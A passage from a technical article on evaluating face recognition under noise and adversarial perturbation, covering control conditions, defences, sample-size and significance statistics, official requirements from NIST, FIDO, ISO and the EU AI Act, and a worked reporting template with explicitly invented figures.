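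All these networks are now outdated. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, ArcFace and AdaFace still classify more than 96% of pairs correctly under Gaussian noise with σ of about 46 grey levels, close to the strongest in the 2016 experiment. The improvement is probably real, but its size is unknown because deciding whether two pictures show the same person is much easier than finding one person among 4,249. AlexNet and the 2019 ResNet results are weak baselines for a vendor's new product because free software surpassed them years ago.

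### Control conditions

Clean images are the first control. They must go through the same cropping, compression and defence as the noisy ones, and be evaluated at the same match threshold. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of noise with the effect of differences in processing or threshold.

The second control is a system that ignores the images. It may guess at random or always answer "no match". If most pairs in the test are impostor pairs, always answering "no match" gives an accuracy above 50%, so random guessing would be too low a baseline.

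An adversarial test also needs controls that apply random changes of the same size and compare the attacked images with people the attacker did not target. A hypothetical impersonation test, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1% on clean images, shows what each control adds.

| Photograph | Compared with | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Target | 0.1% |
| Random change of equal norm | Target | 0.2% |
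| Adversarial change | Target | 40% |
| Adversarial change | Unrelated people | 5% |

The random change hardly helps, so the attack succeeds because of the computed pattern, not the size of the change. The last row shows that the adversarial photograph has also become more similar to people in general. It would match about five people in a gallery of 100 unrelated people. Without that row, a reader might attribute the whole 40% to similarity to the target.

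Noise tests also need comparisons with unrelated people. Karahan and colleagues show one face whose VGG-Face similarity to another photograph of the same person fell from 0.79 to 0.22 as the noise level σ rose from 0 to 50. The system can still recognize the person if strangers score around 0 against the same noisy image, but not if they score around 0.2.

### Do larger networks withstand more?

*RobFR* concludes that larger networks usually resist attacks better, but in Kang and colleagues' comparison of network designs, the smallest network, MobileFace, had the best average accuracy under corruption. Both benchmarks include the same six designs, trained with the same loss function. The trained networks are probably the same too, because their accuracies on clean images agree so closely.

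The table compares the two sets of results. Its dodging and impersonation columns give the median change, in grey levels, needed under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Network | Parameters, millions | Dodging | Impersonation | Accuracy on LFW-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 91.50% |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 88.84% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 89.47% |
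| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 87.98% |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 87.47% |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 91.23% |

The results conflict much less than the conclusions do. ResNet50 and MobileFace are the top two in every column, in varying order. In *RobFR*, ResNet50 needs a larger change than MobileFace under every attack, for both goals and both norms. But this is weak evidence for a rule about size, because ResNet50 is the only large network of the six, and the smallest of the other five does best among them. FaceNet, which has 28 million parameters and a different loss function, needed the smallest dodging change of all 15 ordinary recognizers.

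MobileFace's lead under corruption is just as small, and it depends on salt-and-pepper noise, where MobileFace scores 76.15% and ResNet50 69.04%. The published densities for that noise can't be right. With it excluded, ResNet50 leads by 92.40% to 92.31%. ResNet50 also does better on 12 of the 20 corruptions, and it did best of the six recognizers on all ten changes of appearance that Kang and colleagues tested, including age, pose and make-up.

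*RobFR* measures the distance from a clean photograph to the nearest error found, while LFW-C counts errors at fixed disturbances, so they could rank the same networks differently. Grm and colleagues' results are also evidence against choosing a network by size. Under noise, SqueezeNet, with 3.8 million parameters, did about as well as AlexNet, with 58 million, and better than GoogLeNet, with 22 million.

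### What defences gained and cost

Input transformations change the photograph before recognition. *RobFR* tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer distinct brightness levels, and random resizing and padding. Adversarial training changes the recognizer instead. At each step, a program looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the training error L, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error:

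minimize over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network and y is the person's identity. *RobFR* set ε to 8 grey levels and searched for each perturbation in nine small steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation.

Kang and colleagues later tested the same kinds of defence on LFW-C. For a network called Softmax-IR, the table combines dodging results from *RobFR* with accuracies from Kang and colleagues.

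| Defence | Clean accuracy | Dodging, grey levels | Gaussian noise | All 20 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 0.78 | 81.77% | 91.17% |
| JPEG compression | 99.53% | 0.75 | 80.61% | 90.93% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99.53% | 0.78 | 81.74% | 91.19% |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.48% | 1.86 | 81.34% | 90.71% |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 90.85% | 2.06 | 71.37% | 78.60% |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 90.65% | 2.38 | 79.05% | 80.56% |

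JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction did not improve robustness to this attack. Random resizing more than doubled the change an attacker needed and reduced accuracy only slightly, though an attack that averages over many random versions of the image might need much less. Training with TRADES tripled the necessary change but led to about 20 times as many errors on clean images. The TRADES network also performed poorly on disturbances unlike those in its training, such as simulated fog, where its accuracy was 61.22%, compared with 90.43% for the undefended network.

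The choice of measure can hide this drawback. Under Gaussian noise, the TRADES network made more wrong decisions than the undefended network, 21% against 18%. But it lost a smaller share of its advantage over guessing, 29% against 36%, so a developer could use that measure to claim that the defence improves robustness to noise.

Whether TRADES improves accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise depends on the network. It raised Softmax-IR's accuracy from 64.73% to 68.31%, but the TRADES version trained with ArcFace's loss scored 66.51%, eight percentage points below its undefended counterpart. Reporting only the Softmax-IR result would suggest that the defence works against this noise in general.

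Besides GFPGAN, Kang and colleagues tried two other programs that restore damaged face images, CodeFormer and DiffBIR. Averaged over 19 recognizers and 20 corruptions, GFPGAN raised accuracy by 2.63 points and CodeFormer by 2.25, while DiffBIR made practically no difference. But DiffBIR lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on low-contrast images and by 7.6 on defocus blur. GFPGAN's effect also depended on the recognizer, with a gain of 7.77 points for SphereFace, a weak baseline, and 0.09 for ArcFace.

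The baseline for these gains is unclear. CodeFormer added 37.52 points to Softmax-IR under salt-and-pepper noise. The network's published average is 64.73%, and the two sum to 102%, so the gain can't refer to that average. The differences for individual recognizers all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 6,000, which suggests that they come from a single severity level. The restoration table doesn't give the level. It also has no row for clean images, so it's unknown how much accuracy is lost by restoring undamaged photographs.

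Large models that process both text and images are another possible remedy. On a set of corrupted faces, Kang and colleagues report accuracies of 98.98% for the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, 87.76% for Qwen-VL-Plus, 52.04% for LLaVA-NeXT and 50.00% for InternVL2.5. All four percentages are consistent with a test of just 98 questions, in which the best model would have made one mistake. Kang and colleagues don't give an ordinary recognizer's score on the same questions, so the results don't show that such models recognize noisy faces better than ArcFace does.

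### Equal tuning and unfamiliar noise

A defended recognizer often differs from its baseline in more than the defence. *RobFR* trained its defended networks on CASIA-WebFace, a public face dataset, but does not specify the training data for most of the undefended ones. Part of the nine-point loss in clean accuracy could therefore come from the training data rather than adversarial training.

The same confusion can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose a company retrains its recognizer with noisy images and a million additional faces, and accuracy under noise rises from 82% to 90%. If retraining with the additional faces alone gives 88%, the noisy images contributed only two of the eight points. A fair baseline needs the same network, photographs and training time as the defended recognizer, and its developers must put as much effort into choosing its settings.

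The comparison should also include a median filter, which takes little computation and replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3×3 block around it. With salt-and-pepper noise at 3.8%, five or more of the nine pixels are corrupted in fewer than one block in 100,000, so the filter removes almost every dot. At 27%, the density of the strongest impulse noise in LFW-C, about 0.7% of the filtered pixels would still be pure black or white. The filter also blurs the face slightly. A neural network that beats "no defence" by 20 points under salt-and-pepper noise may not beat this filter, which Kang and colleagues did not test.

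Karahan and colleagues recommend adding degraded images to the training set, and Kang and colleagues suggest training on the corruptions in their own benchmark, LFW-C. Either may help, but a developer who trains on the LFW-C corruptions can no longer use LFW-C as an independent test. Experiments by Geirhos and colleagues and by Zhang and Sun show that such training can protect poorly against disturbances it did not include.

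A test of noise-augmented training should therefore hold out whole types of noise as well as individual photographs. If the developer trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 40 grey levels, the tester can try Gaussian noise with σ = 60, shot noise, salt-and-pepper noise and defocus blur. Good results only at σ = 60 would show that the recognizer has learned to handle Gaussian noise and little else.

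### A minimum set of baselines

A noise test that is meant to support a security claim needs at least these comparisons:

- **The same system on clean images, at the same threshold.** This separates the errors that noise causes from those the system already makes.
- **A strong current recognizer on the same original photographs.** It shows whether a low error rate reflects a good product or an easy test. It needs its own detector and alignment, because cropped faces would give it an advantage.
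- **A system that ignores the image.** Its accuracy is the level that any useful recognizer has to beat.
- **Strangers who are not in the gallery.** Without them, nobody can tell how often the system accepts someone it should reject.
- **The same recognizer without the defence, equally well tuned.** This prevents the defence from taking credit for better data or longer training.
- **A simple filter.** An expensive defence should do better than one that takes a few lines of code.
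- **The defended system on clean images and on unfamiliar noise.** The clean images show what the defence costs honest users, and the unfamiliar noise shows whether it works beyond its training.

If the claim also covers deliberate attacks, the tester has to include two controls. Applying a random change of the same norm as the adversarial one shows whether the attack's search makes a difference compared with a random change. Comparing the attacked photographs with those of unrelated people shows whether they resemble the target specifically or have begun to match everyone.

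## Sample size, uncertainty and what a security claim must state

An error rate from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on how many people and photographs the tester used. Nineteen correct decisions out of 20 give an accuracy of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 99.9%. This interval is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result. With 950 correct out of 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.3%. Security claims need far larger tests, because they usually concern false matches that are supposed to happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

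### What a test with no false matches shows

If a system has a false match rate of p, the chance that it makes no false match in n independent impostor pairs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest FMR that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system produces no false matches in n independent impostor pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false match rate (FMR) is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 3,000 impostor pairs, so a system that matches none of them can support a claim that its FMR is below about 0.1%. To support a claim of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 pairs without a false match. Each false match increases the number of pairs needed.

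| False matches observed | Upper limit for FMR with 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed to support an FMR below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 105,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 170,000 |

A developer should plan to test more than the minimum number of pairs. A system with a true FMR of 0.005%, half the rate the claim allows, would still produce at least one false match in 30,000 pairs 78% of the time, and the test would then fail to support the claim.

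Estimating the FMR takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. With 30 false matches, the 90% confidence interval is about ±30% of the estimate. At an FMR of 0.01%, getting 30 false matches takes 300,000 independent pairs. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026) had only 3,375 impostor pairs for two of its compression methods. The expected number of false matches among them at an FMR of 0.01% is about 0.34, so the paper did not rank those methods at that operating point.

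Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements*, which apply to face login on Windows computers, use a stricter formula:

comparisons = 1 / (1 − confidence) × 1 / FAR

Microsoft's limit on the false acceptance rate (FAR) for faces is 0.001%. At 96% confidence, the formula gives a test size of 2.5 million comparisons, whereas by the reasoning above about 322,000 without an error would be enough. The larger test, however, tolerates some errors. If the comparisons were independent, a system could make 16 false matches in 2.5 million and still support the claim.

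For an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n)

ArcFace's score of 93.21% under Gaussian noise therefore has a margin of error of about ±0.6 points, calculated from 6,000 pairs. The score averages five severity levels and so summarizes 30,000 decisions, but the same 6,000 pairs occur at every level, and a pair that fails at one level will probably fail at the next. The ±0.6 margin is therefore safer to report than the ±0.3 that n = 30,000 would give.

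### Pairs that share people or images

Testers often form every possible pair from their images because doing so requires no extra images. The 500 portraits that Parlayıcı and colleagues used to set their thresholds form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers give their sample size as 500 because each portrait occurs in 499 pairs. A single man whose face the recognizer confuses with many others can cause dozens of false matches.

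Suppose that 500 people provide one photograph each and the system makes no false match. If all 124,750 pairs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the FMR at 0.0024%. If the tester uses each person only once, there are 250 pairs, and the limit is 1.2%. The limit that the data justify lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of about 500.

How much it is worth depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two pairs that share an image. For m images that form m(m − 1)/2 pairs,

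effective number of pairs = [m(m − 1)/2] / [1 + 2(m − 2)ρ]

With 500 images and a correlation of only 0.01, the 124,750 pairs carry about as much information as 11,400 independent ones. Doubling the images quadruples the pairs but only about doubles the effective number, to 23,800. Recruiting more people therefore helps much more than photographing the same people again.

One of Hurtik and Sochor's collections contains 17,534 photographs, which could form 153.7 million pairs, but only 105 people. When Hurtik and Sochor accounted for the small number of people, their confidence intervals became about ten times as wide as intervals calculated from the number of pairs alone. A hundredth as many independent pairs would give intervals of that width.

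A bootstrap by person gives a confidence interval for the error rate. A program draws people at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test had. Some people occur twice or more and others not at all. The program recalculates the error rate from the pairs these people form, never counting two copies of one person as an impostor pair. After a few thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the 95% confidence interval.

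The bootstrap fails when a test contains no errors, because every resample also contains none and the interval is 0% to 0%. The tester should instead use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n, and say whether n counts people or pairs.

### Repeated noise draws

Random noise adds a second source of chance, since a pair that fails with one noise pattern may pass with another. Testers can reduce this by drawing fresh noise several times for each pair. With N independent pairs and R draws per pair, the variance of the measured accuracy is

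(V_pairs + V_noise / R) / N

V_pairs measures how much pairs differ in difficulty, and V_noise measures how much the result for a single pair varies between draws. More draws shrink only the V_noise term.

In an invented test with 6,000 pairs, an accuracy of 95%, V_pairs = 0.03 and V_noise = 0.0175, one draw per pair gives a margin of ±0.55 percentage points and ten draws give ±0.45. A tester who counted the ten draws per pair as 60,000 independent pairs would report ±0.17, but no number of draws on these 6,000 pairs could reduce the margin that far.

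Repeated draws, unlike a single draw, also show whether failures are spread across all pairs or concentrated in a few. An accuracy of 95% may mean that every pair fails in 5% of draws, or that the same 5% of pairs fail in every draw, so the system repeatedly rejects the same people.

### Is a difference of 0.04 points real?

When two recognizers process the same noisy files, most pairs tell the tester nothing about which is better, because both recognizers get them right or both get them wrong. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which they disagree. If b pairs are right only for the first recognizer and c only for the second, the test statistic is

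χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that equally good recognizers would produce it less than 5% of the time. For small counts, the exact version of the test gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

In the published averages on LFW-C, AdaFace leads ArcFace by 0.04 points, or two to three of the 6,000 pairs. Even if AdaFace were correct on every pair where the two models disagreed, it would need six such pairs for a significant lead, so no lead below 0.1 points can be significant on a set of this size.

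The averages cover 100 combinations of corruption and level, which makes 600,000 decisions and a lead of 240, but the decisions are far from independent because each pair occurs 100 times. If they were independent, the lead would be significant provided that the models disagreed on fewer than 15,000 of them. A valid test would count, for each pair, how many of the 100 conditions each model got right, take the difference, and resample by person. If these differences had a standard deviation of five conditions, an invented but modest figure, the margin of error would be about ±0.13 percentage points even before allowing for pairs that share people. That is three times the lead, so the results would not show which model was better.

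The inconsistency in AdaFace's published figures matters much more. Its results for each severity level imply a lead of 1.6 points, or about 97 pairs. The two models would make fewer than 500 errors in total, so a lead that large would be significant even if they never failed on the same pair. But a buyer can't use a significance test to determine which set of published figures is correct.

Benchmarks also involve many comparisons. If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 corruptions at the 5% significance level, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Comparing every pair of the 19 models in LFW-C on every corruption would take 3,420 tests and produce about 171 such differences by chance alone.

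The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which

p_i ≤ 0.05 × i/m

That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. With 20 tests, a lone positive result needs p ≤ 0.0025.

Hurtik and Sochor applied both McNemar's test and resampling by person to their compression study. Of about 2.1 million pairs, 6,562 were classified correctly only with AVIF compression and 6,545 only with WebP, which is no evidence of a difference (p = 0.89). Yet 211 of 220 comparisons on that collection remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, though many of the differences were negligible. On one recognizer, the difference between JPEG-AI and the researchers' own method had a corrected p-value of 0.0002, while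 intervals from resampling people overlapped on all four recognizers. McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, but these millions of pairs overlapped, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't account for that. For a benchmark built from all possible pairs, a bootstrap of the paired difference, by person, would be the better test.

Parlayıcı and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over images to estimate how much alignment reduces attack success. For MI-FGSM, the estimated drop was between 28.8 and 32.2 points. They also ran McNemar's exact test on each of the four recognizers separately, since an average can hide a recognizer on which nothing changed.

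### An adversary who can try again

A confidence interval around an average describes ordinary users, who take whatever noise the camera gives them. An intruder needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p and the attempts are independent, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Both assumptions can fail, as two hypothetical systems show, each with an average FMR of 0.1% under random noise. In the first, every impostor pair matches in 0.1% of noise draws, so 50 attempts give any intruder a 4.9% chance of matching at least once. In the second, one impostor pair in 1,000 always matches and the others never do. Retrying the same account doesn't help an intruder in the second system, but one who can choose among many accounts may find one that always accepts him.

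The formula also does not limit the chance of success for an adversary who learns from earlier attempts. If the system reveals its similarity scores, the adversary can keep only the changes that raise the score, so p grows from one attempt to the next. Testing with more random noise will not reproduce this increase.

Official limits on failed attempts show how much the number of attempts matters. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's rules for logging in to its online services, allow five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if the system adequately detects presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera something meant to deceive it, such as a printed photograph or a mask. Once that limit is reached, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and it must switch off biometric login after 50 failures, or 100 with attack detection.

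The table applies the formula to two of NIST's figures, an FMR of one in 10,000 and a 7% acceptance rate for presentation attacks.

| Attempts | Stranger using his own face, FMR 0.01% | Presentation attack accepted 7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high for someone who holds up the same mask 100 times, since a mask that has failed twice will tend to fail again. They may be about right for someone who changes the mask or the lighting between attempts. The 90 attempts after the first ten would take at least 45 minutes, which is a serious obstacle at an office door but a small one for a thief with a stolen phone.

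### What official documents require

ISO/IEC 19795-1, last revised in 2021, is the international standard for testing and reporting biometric performance. It defines how to calculate and report error rates, but it sets no pass mark, does not require tests with added noise, and leaves deliberate attacks to other standards.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, revised in 2023, covers the testing of presentation attack detection. Its main measure for a whole system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attempts with a given type of fake that the system accepts. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the new edition adds a measure that combines IAPAR with the false rejection rate. A system can't score well on this measure by rejecting nearly everyone, as it can on IAPAR alone. This standard sets no limits either.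 It covers printed adversarial glasses but not a perturbed image file that is never presented to a camera.

NIST's guidelines require a system to have an FMR of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group at a fixed threshold, and to be tested to ISO/IEC 19795-1. Face systems must also include presentation attack detection. The guidelines recommend an FNMR below 5% and an IAPAR below 7%. Applying the FMR limit to every group makes the test much larger. A tester who reports results for two sexes and three ranges of skin tone needs about 30,000 independent impostor pairs in each of the five groups, with no false matches.

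NIST states that the FMR limit applies to strangers who make no effort to deceive the system, and gives this as one reason a face may never be the only login factor. The guidelines cite noise in the sensor's measurement as a reason systems need a threshold, but prescribe no noise test. They recommend checking that the sensor is genuine to counter injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds an image into the system. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection attack detection to its criteria.

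The most detailed limits are in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The alliance is an industry body for login without passwords, and its laboratories test complete systems on live people. One programme certifies biometric components for devices, at four levels:

| Level | People tested | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | IAPAR for each type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
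| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

The table follows FIDO's summary of its levels, but a later passage in the same document contradicts it, giving levels 1 and 1+ a false acceptance limit of 1% and levels 2 and 2+ a limit of 0.01%. The summary is probably right, because 25 people form 300 pairs, enough by the rule of three to support a limit of 1%, and 245 people form 29,890 pairs, enough to support almost exactly 0.01%. A test on 25 people is too small to support a claim of 0.01%, and vendors at the two lower levels must instead submit their own data for that claim, which the laboratory checks for consistency with its results.

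FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, more lenient than the usual 95%, to be below the limit for false acceptance and false rejection. With no false matches among n independent pairs, the one-sided upper bound is about 1.6/n for 80% confidence and 3/n for 95%. The presentation attack tests are smaller, with 15 people. If a type of mask either always or never works on a given person, no success on 15 people would show only that it works on fewer than about 18% of people, at 95% confidence.

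Under FIDO Alliance rules, a genuine transaction counts as a false rejection if every attempt fails to acquire a face. In a presentation attack, a failure to acquire counts as a successful defence. The false acceptance rate excludes failures to acquire, so a faulty camera can't improve it.

A second FIDO programme covers face checks for opening accounts remotely. It limits users to five transactions and requires vendors to document their protection against injection attacks. The laboratory checks these documents but does not attempt an attack. An optional test of demographic differences measures only false rejections, so passing it does not show that a system meets NIST's FMR limit for every group.

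Article 15 of the EU AI Act is broader but contains no numbers. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how it was measured. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which would include camera noise. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make the model err, such as adversarial perturbations. The Act's high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted people, but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as many doors and phones do.

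Harmonised European standards are meant to turn these duties into requirements a laboratory can test. The European Commission first asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but both were still drafting at the end of that year.

| Document | Numerical limits | Added noise | Digital perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | None | No required test | Not covered |
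| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | None | No required test | Not covered |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Required for FMR, recommended for FNMR and IAPAR | No required test | Advice on checking the sensor, no attack test |
| FIDO requirements, version 4.1 | Required for false acceptance, false rejection and IAPAR | No required test | Documentation only, for remote identity checks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | General duty of resilience | General duty, no specified test |

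A product can meet NIST's or FIDO's limits without its vendor knowing how it responds to Gaussian noise with σ = 25 or to a perturbation of two grey levels. To make a claim about either, the vendor has to run a separate test and describe it.

### A reporting template

The entries on the right describe an invented test of an invented door system. The numbers are made up, but the percentages follow from the counts.

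| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System and version | DoorCheck 4.2, verification against one stored photograph |
| Input path | Built-in detector, five-point alignment, averaging resize to 112×112 pixels |
| Noise law and strength | Gaussian, σ = 25 grey levels, independent for each pixel value, then rounded and clipped to 0–255 |
| Point of injection | Full door-camera photograph, before detection; stored photograph left clean |
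| Threshold and calibration data | 0.31, set for an FMR of 0.01% on clean images of 3,000 other people, then frozen |
| People and trials | 2,000 people with one genuine attempt each; every acquired face also compared with 1,999 strangers |
| Treatment of rejections | 60 missed faces (3.0%) counted as false rejections and left out of FMR and FNMR |
| FNMR | 40 of 1,940, or 2.1% (95% interval 1.5–2.8%) |
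| FMR | 310 of 3,878,060, or 0.008% (95% interval 0.004–0.013%, resampled by person) |
| Noise draws | One in the main test; ten further draws gave false rejection rates of 4.7–5.3% |
| Baselines | Same system on clean images: 1.0% false rejections, FMR 0.006%. Open ArcFace model with its own detector on the noisy images: 6.2% false rejections, FMR 0.009% |
| Attacker model | Strangers who make no effort to deceive; one attempt |
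| Excluded conditions | Other noise, blur, poor light, masks, turned heads, presentation attacks, injected files, adversarial perturbation |

The report should include the method used to compute each interval because, as the FMR row shows, the method can change the conclusion. Treating all 3.9 million comparisons as independent would give an interval of 0.007–0.009%, and the vendor could claim an FMR below 0.01% under noise. Resampling by person puts the upper end at 0.013%, so the test does not support that claim.

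The vendor's original slogan was "95% accurate under noise". DoorCheck did accept 1,900 of the 2,000 genuine users, so the 95% can stay, with its meaning attached. With the same invented numbers, a supportable claim would read:

> With Gaussian noise of σ = 25 grey levels added to the door camera's photographs, DoorCheck 4.2 accepted 95.0% of 2,000 genuine users at the first attempt (95% interval 94.0–95.9%). It accepted 99.0% of them without noise. The 5.0% it rejected include the 3.0% of users whose faces it did not detect. At the same threshold, the false match rate for strangers who did not try to deceive the system was 0.008% (0.004–0.013%). We did not test other disturbances, repeated attempts or deliberate attacks.

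To make a claim about attacks as well, the vendor needs a separate experiment and a separate statement. For example, the same system could also produce this invented result: "An attacker had full knowledge of DoorCheck 4.2, including its alignment and threshold, and could change each pixel value of the submitted file by up to two grey levels. The attacker impersonated the chosen target in 312 of 1,000 attempts on separate pairs of people (31%, 95% interval 28–34%)."
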